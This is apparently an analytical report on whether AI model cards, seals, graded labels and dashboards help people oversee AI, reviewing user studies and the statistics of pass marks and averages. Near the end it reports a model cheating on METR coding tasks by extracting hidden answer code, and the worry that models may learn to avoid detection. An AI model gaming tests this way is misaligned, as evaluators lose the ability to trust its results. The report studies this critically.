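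Researchers have already run similar experiments on other subjects. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) compared a table with text alone for presenting the harms and benefits of medical treatments. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,305 participants who matched the UK census. They tested comprehension and later recall on two topics, a treatment and a preventive measure. An experiment on AI documentation could use a similar design, with two AI systems instead of two medical topics.

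It would also need a better measure of success than the quality of an email. One of the systems should have a defect serious enough for independent specialists to agree that a supermarket shouldn't use it, such as a checkout that often charges the wrong person. The other should be sound. All versions would have to disclose the defect, and participants could approve the system, reject it or ask for specific information. The best version would lead the most people to reject the defective system, or to ask the question that exposed the defect, while still approving the sound one.

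## Does seeing a model's performance and limits change how far people rely on it?

Information about a model's performance changes how often people follow the model. In experiments so far, people have used it mainly to choose between systems or decide how much to trust one in general. There is much less evidence that it helps them notice when a particular answer is wrong. In one study, people who had learned about a model's weaknesses trusted it more than those who had not.

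### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Before buying a model, an organisation usually knows only the accuracy that the developer measured, but a trial gives it some results of its own. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an early set of experiments on how people weigh these two kinds of evidence. In the first experiment, 1,994 people in the United States read about the two people on each of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of them wanted to meet the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

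Some participants got no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and the model's score, which was always 80%. The researchers had trained four models that achieved the stated accuracies on a test of 500 people, but all four made the same predictions for the 40 dates, so participants received the same advice whichever figure they had read.

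Yin and colleagues measured behaviour by recording how often people changed their prediction to match the model's, and opinion by asking them at the end to rate their trust in the model during each half of the study from 1 to 10. Stated accuracy significantly affected both. The effect was smaller after people had seen the model's actual score, but it remained. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

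It may have been reasonable to keep paying attention to the stated figure, because the model's score of 80% was based on only 20 predictions, 16 of them correct. Models with quite different accuracy could get that score. A model that is right 70% of the time would get 16 or more out of 20 about one time in four, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer about one time in eight.

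In the second experiment, the researchers varied the score people saw halfway through. When the model had got everything right, stated accuracy still mattered. When it had got only 55% right, stated accuracy had at most a very small effect. This was sensible too, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would almost never get as few as 11 out of 20 right. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy was. People seemed to trust the model more if it had scored higher than they had, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy.

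Judging by these results, a hospital committee could probably use a short trial on 20 of the hospital's own scans to change people's minds about a tool whose accuracy had been wildly exaggerated. But the trial might not correct a smaller exaggeration, because 20 scans can't reveal one reliably and because people keep giving some weight to the figure they read first.

The experiments don't show that anyone became better at recognising the model's errors. The behavioural measure goes up when people switch to the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. People who had read "95%" were more willing to follow the same advice than people who had read "60%", but they knew no more about which of the 40 predictions were wrong. Yin and colleagues also warn that people might behave differently when the stakes are much higher, such as when doctors make life-or-death decisions.

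### A market with good and poor systems

Participants in the speed-dating study had only one model, whereas an organisation can often choose between several or use none. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this kind of choice with 330 people recruited through Prolific. Each person made ten decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 10 pence for each correct answer, whether they or the AI gave it. They didn't see a system's answer before delegating, so they couldn't override it.

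Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones only 15% of the time. The researchers varied how many of the ten were poor (three, six or nine) and how much people could find out about them:

- With no disclosure, people saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy in tests, which was either about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did one in three of the poor ones. A low score therefore always meant a poor system, while a high score was only a clue.
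- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good systems with certainty. Only one group, with nine poor systems out of ten, had this information.

To judge people's choices, Erlei and colleagues compared them with those of an imaginary person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that six of the ten systems are poor. All four good systems have a high score, and so do two of the poor ones. A system with a high score is then good with a probability of four in six:

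P(good, given a high score) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3

Someone who picks a system at random can expect it to be right 45% of the time (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15%), compared with 65% for someone who picks one with a high score (2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15%). From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. The best choice is therefore to answer alone without scores and to delegate with them. A correct answer earned 30 coins in the experiment, so compared with answering alone, delegating loses an average of 3 coins per decision without scores and gains an average of 3 with them.

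The same calculation for the other two markets gives a different result, because the scores don't change whether delegating is worthwhile:

| Poor systems, of 10 | System picked at random is right | System with a high score is right | Best choice without scores | Best choice with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Delegate | Delegate |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Answer alone | Delegate |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | Answer alone | Answer alone |

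The researchers measured how often people delegated, which systems they chose and how much they earned. People who saw the scores chose poor systems significantly less often in all three markets. When three systems were poor, they got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than people without scores, and when six were poor, about 0.8 more. When nine were poor, the gain was only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. In that market, even a system with a high score was more likely to be poor than good.

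However, the scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. Across the groups with and without scores, people delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. This was far too small an adjustment by the researchers' benchmark, under which most people should have delegated nearly everything when three systems were poor and nearly nothing when nine were. People also learned little over the 30 rounds, though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. When asked how many systems were poor, they guessed too high when there were few and too low when there were many.

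The scores could also help people decide whether to delegate at all. Two out of three poor systems had a low score, so four low scores in a set of ten meant six poor systems, and six low scores meant nine. Anyone who knew this ratio could count the low scores and answer alone when there were six. People used the scores to choose a system but don't seem to have used them to decide whether to delegate. A committee comparing three vendors could easily do the same, choosing the best of the three without asking whether it is better than the hospital's radiologists.

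More information didn't solve this problem either. People with full disclosure almost always avoided poor systems, and they got about three more decisions right in every ten than people with no information in the same market. But they delegated only 57.7% of decisions when they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

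Of the five studies, this one gives the best evidence that disclosure can make people more discriminating, because participants chose between good and poor systems and their own money depended on the choice. But the test was easy, since a system that is right 15% of the time on a question with two possible answers does much worse than a coin toss. Real products are likely to differ less, and a low test score doesn't always mean that a product is poor.

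### Warning people about a weakness

Developers usually describe a model's limits in words or examples rather than as a rating that buyers can compare. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested how such information affects trust among 418 people in the UK, selected to match the population in age, sex and region. Participants saw 15 photographs of moles and other skin marks, each with an AI model's melanoma score, a second score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction most.

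All participants read about the system and its overall accuracy beforehand, but the rest of the introduction differed:

| Group | Extra material in the introduction |
|---|---|
| Low information | None |
| Positive examples | Two cases with clear-cut, reliable predictions |
| Negative examples | Two cases with very uncertain predictions |
| Both | One case of each kind |
| Limitations | One case of each kind, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction |

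For each of the 15 cases, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Those with the closest accuracy estimates could earn a bonus. Participants also answered a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system before and after the 15 cases. All of these measures are opinions, and nobody had to decide whether to follow a prediction or see a doctor.

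The limitations group trusted the predictions more than the low-information group, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. Their accuracy estimates were also about six points higher. On the general questionnaire, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how trusting people were beforehand and a few other characteristics. Whether the two examples were positive or negative did not significantly affect any of the ratings.

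The group that saw both kinds of example had the same introduction as the limitations group except for the demonstration, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The higher trust may therefore come from having any extra material, rather than from the developer admitting weaknesses. This would fit Bracamonte and colleagues' results with shorter and longer model cards.

A higher rating would be an improvement if people had been too sceptical before. Ventura and colleagues tested this by calculating the gap between each person's ratings and the model's actual performance. The gap differed significantly between the low-information and limitations groups on three of the six performance measures when calculated from trust ratings, and on four when calculated from accuracy estimates. The researchers call these differences inconsistent.

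They also conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The model made more errors in some of the five sets of 15 cases than in others. On average, the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the model's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70, and the model is right for 60% of the cases in one set and 75% in another. The first group's ratings are off by 10 points and the second group's by five, so the set seems to matter even though nobody noticed the model's errors. The two effects were much closer in the trust ratings themselves, where the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

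People's ratings didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases. They had little to learn from, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, whereas participants in the speed-dating study learned the model's score halfway through. A patient who uses a skin-cancer app at home has similarly little to learn from, but a hospital can learn from the tool's mistakes if somebody records which results turned out to be wrong.

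### A chart of past results, or questions about the case

The diabetes experiment in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers recruited 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes through Prolific. In each of 20 questions, participants saw photographs of two meals and chose the better one for keeping blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. They first chose alone, then saw an AI's suggestion, then saw it again with one of six aids, and could change their answer after each viewing. Eighteen participants used each aid.

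The counts in the preprint show that people badly needed help judging when to follow the AI. When participants had first picked the right meal and the AI suggested the wrong one, they changed to the wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had first picked the wrong meal and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They therefore switched at a slightly higher rate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The average result still improved, because the AI was right in more than three quarters of all cases.

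Chen and colleagues then compared how far people followed correct and incorrect suggestions before and after seeing the aid. This comparison measures behaviour and is close to the two-rate measure of appropriate reliance described at the start.

| Aid | What participants saw or did | Change in telling right suggestions from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | A short reason for the suggestion | No significant change |
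| Visual explanation | The foods in each photograph, marked and named | No significant change |
| Confidence levels | The AI's confidence, and an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right | Significant gain |
| Self-rating | Participants entered their confidence in themselves and in the AI | No significant change |
| Questions | Questions from the AI about how the foods would affect blood sugar | Significant gain |
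| Performance chart | The AI's and the participant's results on earlier questions | Slight fall, not significant |

The performance chart, which most resembles what a model card or dashboard contains, didn't help. One participant said the bar chart gave them "a visual 'faith' in the AI", which aptly describes a general increase in trust.

One plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a chart of past results, such as eight correct answers out of the last ten, gives people the same reason to accept every suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. A question about the foods on the plate makes people look at the case again, and they may discover a mistake. Two participants noticed that the AI had mentioned pizza when there was none in the photograph, and one said this made them want to choose the other meal. The AI's confidence also varies from case to case, so it can help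 people identify which suggestions most need checking.

The same table contains evidence against this conjecture. The text and visual explanations were also about the meals in front of the participant, yet neither produced a significant gain. Perhaps people read an explanation passively but have to examine the meals to answer a question. But the foods named in the visual explanation could have exposed the AI's mistakes just as well, so the difference between these aids may also be due to chance.

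The results are fragile. With 18 people per aid, only a large effect would normally be significant, and the preprint doesn't report the size of any change in reliance. The gain was significant only with the questions, but this doesn't prove that they worked better than the chart, because Chen and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two on this measure. Everyone saw the aid last, so some people may have improved just by considering the meals a third time.

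The preprint also contradicts itself about the questions. According to the main discussion, the questions improved reliance, but a later passage refers to their "reduced reliance calibration". The text also attributes a significant fall in trust to the questions, while the table of results attributes it to the performance chart. Establishing that questions from an AI make people more careful would require a larger study with published figures.

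### Which facts on a label make people accept a device?

The studies above mostly showed people information about accuracy or errors. A label can also mention regulatory approval, privacy or a doctor's role, which may matter as much to the reader. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested eight such facts with 340 US adults who had recently seen a doctor (*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*). The imaginary product was a smartwatch app that looks for atrial fibrillation, like the AF Watch in Yoo and colleagues' patient label.

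In the first of two experiments, participants saw 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in all eight facts at once, so the researchers could estimate how much each fact changed the chance that people would choose a device. The experiment measured only what people said they would choose and did not observe real use.

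| Fact on the label | Increase in acceptance, in percentage points | Increase in trust, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's doctor or other clinician checks the results | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| What the AI adds to usual care | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| High rather than low performance | 14.9 | 16.6 |
| Approval by a regulator | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| Data sharing only if the patient agrees, rather than unless the patient objects | 10.9 | 9.0 |
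| Endorsement by medical experts | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| External rather than internal testing | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Problems sought in advance, rather than dealt with as they arise | 0.7 (could be chance) | 0.1 (could be chance) |

People did respond to performance, but they cared little about whether the test was internal or external. This could be a serious mistake. Independent researchers measured a much lower AUC for Epic's sepsis model than the developer had. An external test is one of the better reasons to believe a performance figure, and a patient who ignores it might choose a device with an impressive internal result over one with a slightly lower but better-tested result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such procedural facts may be too abstract for lay readers. A label could instead explain the consequence, for example that nobody has tested the device on patients at other hospitals.

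Readers also differed in which facts influenced them. High performance raised acceptance by 19.4 points among people who were good with numbers, but only by 9.8 among those who were not. A doctor's involvement raised acceptance by 25.3 points among people who knew little about AI, compared with 9.6 among those who knew a lot. If executives without technical training respond the same way, an assurance that "a human checks every result" may persuade them more easily than an error rate.

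The first experiment can't show how many people would refuse both devices, because participants had to choose one. In the second experiment, each person rated four labels one at a time. High performance, regulatory approval and a doctor's involvement all made people more likely to say they would use the device. Approval and a doctor's involvement also made them less likely to say they would seek a second opinion (odds ratios of 0.63 and 0.75). If 63% of people would otherwise seek one, which is about the average across all the labels, the share would fall to roughly 51% with approval and 56% with a doctor's involvement.

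Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A second opinion is one of the few checks a patient can make, and two of the facts that most encouraged people to accept the device also made them less inclined to seek one. It may be reasonable for patients to leave the checking to a doctor who does it. But the doctor might have little time and assume that the regulator has already dealt with the main risks. A label that raises acceptance could then reduce the number of people who look for errors.

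### Better choices between models, but not between answers

Disclosing a model's accuracy seems to help people choose between products more than it helps them judge individual answers. Accuracy scores differ between products, so people can use them to avoid poor ones, as they did in the AI market. But a product's score is the same for everything it produces, so it can't show people which answers to question. It can make them more or less willing to follow the product, which is mostly what Yin and colleagues observed. A hospital committee may therefore choose a better tool after seeing a good summary, while the hospital's radiologists go on accepting the same share of the tool's errors.

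Information about a model's limits might help users with single answers if they can recognise the cases it refers to. In Ventura and colleagues' demonstration, people had no way to know which of the 15 predictions would have changed if someone had rotated or blurred the photograph. If the information were instead that the model has a higher error rate for patients with a previous head operation, a radiologist could check the patient's record to see whether it applies.

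Suppose a tool reads 100 head scans. It makes eight errors on the 20 scans of patients who have had such an operation and four on the other 80. The radiologists have time to recheck 20 scans, and a recheck always catches any error in the tool's reading.

| What the radiologists know | Which scans they recheck | Errors found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is 88% accurate | Any 20 | 2 or 3 on average |
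| The tool is 60% accurate after a head operation and 95% accurate otherwise | The 20 scans after an operation | 8 |

The tool and the time spent on checking are the same in both rows. None of the five studies tested this kind of warning, so it is unknown whether radiologists would remember it and act on it during a busy shift.

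## Do seals and graded labels make people more or less watchful?

A seal may make people less watchful before they have used a system. Only one experiment on AI seals and grades is known to have measured this, and the effect faded once people had worked with the system. The others mostly tested whether a seal or grade makes people trust a product or want to use it, which doesn't show whether they would check it less.

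### What a missing seal means

Certification, on a definition quoted in NTIA's *proof of claims and trustworthiness*, a US government text, means that an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. A seal tells the buyer only that the system passed. A graded label, such as the Nutri-Score on European food packets, places the product on a scale and can therefore also report a poor result. (A fact label without grades leaves the verdict to the reader.) Suppose a certifier looks at three of the four tools on a market:

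| Tool | Result of the assessment | With a seal | With a graded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Far above the minimum | Seal | High |
| B | Just above the minimum | Seal | Intermediate |
| C | Below the minimum | Nothing | Low |
| D | Never assessed | Nothing | Nothing |

With a seal, buyers can't tell A from B or C from D. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, explains how the missing seal on tool C can mislead a buyer. Because certification is often voluntary, the buyer may generously assume that nobody has assessed the tool yet. A grade prevents this assumption only if the scheme publishes the results of tools that fail. Pfeuffer also describes a scheme whose lowest grade means that a product meets the minimum requirements, so tool C could again end up without a label.

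### The experiment that measured vigilance

Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues published *Certified But Imperfect* at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in April 2026, according to *Portrait of Magdalena Wischnewski*, a page from the lead author's research centre, RC Trust. The results given here come second-hand from a summary, also titled *Certified But Imperfect*, by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI advice to businesses. In the experiment, 644 people identified bacterial infestation using an AI system that was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

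| Average score before use | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Vigilance | 3.67 | 3.87 |

After people had used the system, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. The system's reliability had become the strongest predictor of both.

OwnYourAI presents the first row as a 10.65% increase in trust. Such percentages mean little, because they depend on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had started the numbering one lower, the averages would have been 2.53 and 2.19, and the same answers would have shown a 15.5% increase. The differences in points, 0.34 for trust and 0.20 for vigilance, are more informative. But it is hard to say whether these differences are large, because the summary gives neither the length of the scale nor the spread of the answers.

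The summary also omits how the researchers measured vigilance. They probably used a questionnaire, since they had scores from people who had not yet used the system. Two of them had already helped develop a suitable one, described in *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* (Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer, 2025). Its 30 items cover ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. Older trust questionnaires were only weakly related to some of these parts, especially vigilance. Vigilance therefore seems to be partly separate from trust, and a radiologist could think highly of a tool and still monitor it.

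If the 2026 experiment used this scale, lower vigilance means that people described themselves as less watchful, not that they checked fewer of the system's answers. They had no answers to check before they used the system.

When a system turned out to be unreliable, it fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. Yet people with an unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. OwnYourAI calls this more appropriate reliance, but does not report how often they followed its wrong advice. The seal may just have made them more willing to follow any advice.

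### Who issued the seal

Two years earlier, a similar team had found much less. In *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except that people who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the system more.

This exception makes sense, because a seal conveys its issuer's judgment, and people have little reason to rely on an issuer they don't know. But the seal may not be the cause. People who readily trust institutions may also readily trust AI, in which case a better-known issuer wouldn't necessarily make a seal more persuasive.

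People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had different views on who should issue labels. One thought a label would help because professionals had approved it. Another wanted something centralised, so that not everyone could "make up their own label". Others accepted self-certification as long as they could see the certification framework and check for themselves whether a system worked as they expected, which is the closest of the three attitudes to oversight.

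The participants in the 2024 study were less able to check. They wanted verification of an AI system more than anything else, but they understood verification seals less than any other kind. In computing, verification usually means establishing that a program meets its specification. A committee member could easily take it to mean that someone had confirmed the tool works on patients.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of programs that give investment advice, reviews other possible reasons for the conflicting results. Participants in one earlier experiment may not have known what the label stood for. There may also be a "trust tipping point": a label can raise trust in a system that seems doubtful, but not in one people already consider trustworthy enough. If so, a seal would influence buyers most when they have the most reason to examine the product.

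### Labels and the intention to use a product

Studies tend to find that labels raise trust among people who have not used a system, as the bacteria experiment did before participants used theirs. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people. Labels significantly increased their trust and willingness to use AI, whether the stakes were low or high.

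*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three experiments with descriptions of AI in use. A simple certification label raised both cognitive trust, which rests on a judgment of a system's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is an emotional bond with it. The label also raised people's intention to use the system, mainly by raising cognitive trust, so people seem to have treated it as evidence that the system was competent.

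Labels that named the principles of trustworthy AI worked better than plain ones. But a list of principles shows what the certifier looked for, not how well the system did. People may have responded just to there being more text. This may also have happened in the skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues, where trust was higher after a longer introduction.

De Almeida and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do, not the increased "adoption" mentioned in the paper's subtitle. They recruited the 128 participants in the first experiment through social media and direct messages. The participants were 28 years old on average and mostly lived in Germany. They were not spending an organisation's money, and the experiments only described a system, so there were no outputs to check. The experiments therefore can't show whether a label makes people careless.

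Research has shown that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less willing to use it. This caution is sensible if most good products have a label. But if certification is expensive and few developers have applied, it would count against a good tool from a small company.

### Grades that lower trust

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested labels that could give a product a low grade. First, 102 people rated their trust in and anxiety about imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, with no information about data protection. They then learned about a three-level label for data security and privacy and rated products labelled low, intermediate or high. Everyone saw both a traffic-light graphic and a text version.

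Trust rose and anxiety fell as the grade improved. Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with an intermediate grade, so a low grade reduced trust below the level for an unlabeled product. A seal can't do this, because a product that fails doesn't get one. The differences between grades may have been larger than they would be in a shop, since the same people saw all three levels in quick succession.

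The two versions of the label had different strengths:

| | Text version | Graphical version |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the product | Higher | Lower |
| Anxiety about the product | Lower | Higher |
| Extra price people would pay for a better grade | Lower | Higher |

Pfeuffer concludes that text is better suited to increasing trust, while graphics might appeal more to companies and take less time to read. For oversight, the better format would be the one whose grades change trust the most, lowering it for badly graded products and raising it for well graded ones. The study found some evidence that the effect of the format depended on the grade, with a Bayes factor of 4, meaning that the data were four times as likely if it did as if it didn't. The evidence that the grades themselves affected trust was much stronger, with a Bayes factor 45 digits long.

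In her 2026 study, Pfeuffer replaced the privacy grade with an overall grade based on the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and added product pictures and brand logos. Among 100 people, higher grades again raised trust, acceptance, intention to use and the price people considered fair, but did not change opinions of the brand. People again rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the middle grade.

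That last result gives developers a reason to avoid being graded. A developer who expects a low grade does better without a label, since buyers will then assume the product is average. If grading is voluntary, buyers may see mostly good grades, and the scheme will work much like a seal. Buyers could become more suspicious of unlabelled products as labels become familiar. Participants in Pfeuffer's 2025 study rated the unlabelled products before they heard about the labels, whereas those in de Almeida and colleagues' experiment became suspicious of an unlabelled system after seeing a labelled one. Meanwhile, an agency head can refuse to consider any product without a grade.

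Neither of Pfeuffer's studies shows that people check a badly graded product more carefully. The closest evidence, which is about warnings, is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw a basic notice that they were dealing with AI, and the rest saw a warning about the flattery or about its impact.

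The basic notice made no significant difference to how people saw the chatbot. Both explicit warnings lowered trust slightly. The flattery warning had the largest effect, which was on moral trust (*d* = −0.18). A person who saw that warning would trust the chatbot less than a person who saw no label only about 55% of the time. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

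### When a seal can replace a check

The best argument for seals is that few buyers can test a model as well as a specialist. A hospital committee with four hours to make a decision might reasonably spend that time on questions about its own patients and leave the general testing to a certifier. Whether this works depends on how strict the certifier is.

Suppose there are 100 tools on the market, 60 sound and 40 defective. The hospital's own check catches three quarters of the defective ones and never rejects a sound one. A strict certifier passes 57 of the sound tools and 4 of the defective ones. A lax certifier passes the same number of sound tools but 28 defective ones.

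| How the hospital chooses | Tools that get through | Defective ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Own check, no seal | 70 | 10 (14%) |
| Strict seal, no check | 61 | 4 (7%) |
| Strict seal and own check | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Lax seal, no check | 85 | 28 (33%) |
| Lax seal and own check | 64 | 7 (11%) |

Relying on the strict seal instead of its own check saves the hospital work and halves the share of defective tools, but doing the same with the lax seal more than doubles that share. The two seals could look equally official, so to tell them apart, the committee would have to ask how many systems each certifier has turned down and why.

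The case against seals is that people may stop asking such questions once they see one. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, warn that overestimating a system's trustworthiness can reduce vigilance and oversight. The lower vigilance scores in the bacteria experiment fit this concern, as does Zhu and colleagues' finding that patients were less inclined to seek a second opinion about a device with regulatory approval. But none of these researchers followed an organisation to see whether it cancelled a check because of a seal.

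Even a strict certifier can't do all of the hospital's checking. It can test a bleeding detector against general criteria, but it doesn't know how many of the hospital's patients have had head surgery or how old the scanners are.

### Deciding before using

Radiologists who use a tool every day can learn how reliable it is, and by then, judging by the bacteria experiment, the seal may no longer affect how watchful they are. But the committee that buys the tool usually decides earlier, when a seal has its greatest effect, and the resulting contract can last for years. If the staff are later disappointed, the hospital will already have paid for the tool, trained people to use it and connected it to its other systems.

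OwnYourAI recommends that businesses use the early rise in trust to help with procurement. That is good advice for a seller, but a buyer has more reason to be wary early on, because it can still easily walk away before signing. The committee could ask for a trial on the hospital's own scans before it decides, so that its members have some experience of the tool's errors as well as the certifier's opinion.

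They should also ask which version the certifier examined. In the interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users summarized in OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, the lay users preferred annual checks, while the experts wanted checks tied to updates. If a developer updates a model every three months and the certifier returns once a year, the seal will refer to an outdated version for nine months of the year.

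## How can a visual summary mislead the people who use it?

A visual summary reduces many test results to a few numbers, colours or bars. A committee can read these correctly and still misunderstand the model, because the problem may lie in a step that the summary doesn't show. Most of these problems can be fixed, but the fixes require more money or space, or make the summary more complicated.

### Pass marks

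Suppose a hospital accepts a diagnostic tool only if it is at least 90% accurate. The vendor tests the tool on 200 cases, it gets 182 right, and its score of 91% turns green on a pass/fail card like the one from SAS. Another 200 cases would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error, which depends on the score *p* and the number of cases *n*, measures how much such scores vary by chance:

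standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.0202

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score:

0.91 ± 1.96 × 0.0202 ≈ 0.87 to 0.95

Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of tests. The tool's true accuracy could easily be 88%, which is below the pass mark. A tool with that accuracy would still get a green light in more than one in five tests. If the vendor ran the test on three separate sets of 200 cases and showed only the best result, its chance of a green light would be over half.

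The card could instead turn green only if the whole interval is above 90%, and amber if the pass mark falls inside it. With 200 cases, a tool would then need 187 right answers to turn the card green, and a tool with a true accuracy of 92% would miss that mark about three times in four. A larger test would help, but for a score of 91% to turn green, the vendor would need about 3,150 cases, each with a confirmed diagnosis. Even then, the interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if the vendor had tested the tool on the wrong kind of patient.

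Many test results are published without the information a reader needs to judge whether they could be due to chance. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. One of those studies examined 24 leading benchmarks for language models and found that no more than ten included repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

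### Averages

Suppose an AI tool is 96% accurate for one group of patients, 95% for a second and 70% for a third, and the groups are the same size. Its average accuracy is (96 + 95 + 70) / 3 = 87%. A committee that sees only the average might think the tool works fairly well for everyone, although it is wrong for three in ten patients in the third group.

Small groups are even easier to miss. If the third group makes up only a tenth of the patients and the other two are equal in size, the average rises to 93%, and the tool passes the 90% mark.

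One remedy is to show the worst group's result beside the average, as the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues can show a model's worst answers, but results for small groups are unreliable. A group that makes up a tenth of 200 cases has only 20, and if the tool gets 14 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that group runs from about 50% to 90%. When there are many small groups, at least one is also likely to score badly by chance. If a tool is 90% accurate for each of ten groups and the vendor tests it on 20 people from each, the chance that at least one group scores 80% or lower is about 76%. A committee could then needlessly deny that group a useful tool. The summary should therefore give the number of cases beside the worst result, and the vendor may have to recruit more patients from small groups before the test.

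### Choices behind a single number

In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this differs from how long the model can keep running. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

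The model cheated in some of the tasks. In one, it extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

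METR considers none of these estimates robust. When it left out attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

On a chart, a single point at 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while a point at 270 hours would suggest that it could do nearly seven weeks of someone's work. An executive might give it very different jobs depending on which point she saw. Neither point would show that METR had detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, which she would need to know to decide how closely to supervise it. METR judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and other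 test scores from OpenAI, so neither point would show its reasons.

Adding a bar for the rate of cheating would help, but readers could misinterpret that too. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A dashboard that coloured every fall in cheating green would make such a drop look reassuring.

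Test conditions can change a result just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. AI models play through a harness, which is software that connects a model to the test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model with one harness and 99.9% with another.

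The Standard harness gives all models the same basic interface, and each model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize considers both results useful. The first allows a fair comparison between models, and the second shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. An organisation that plans to use those features could reasonably look at the higher figure.

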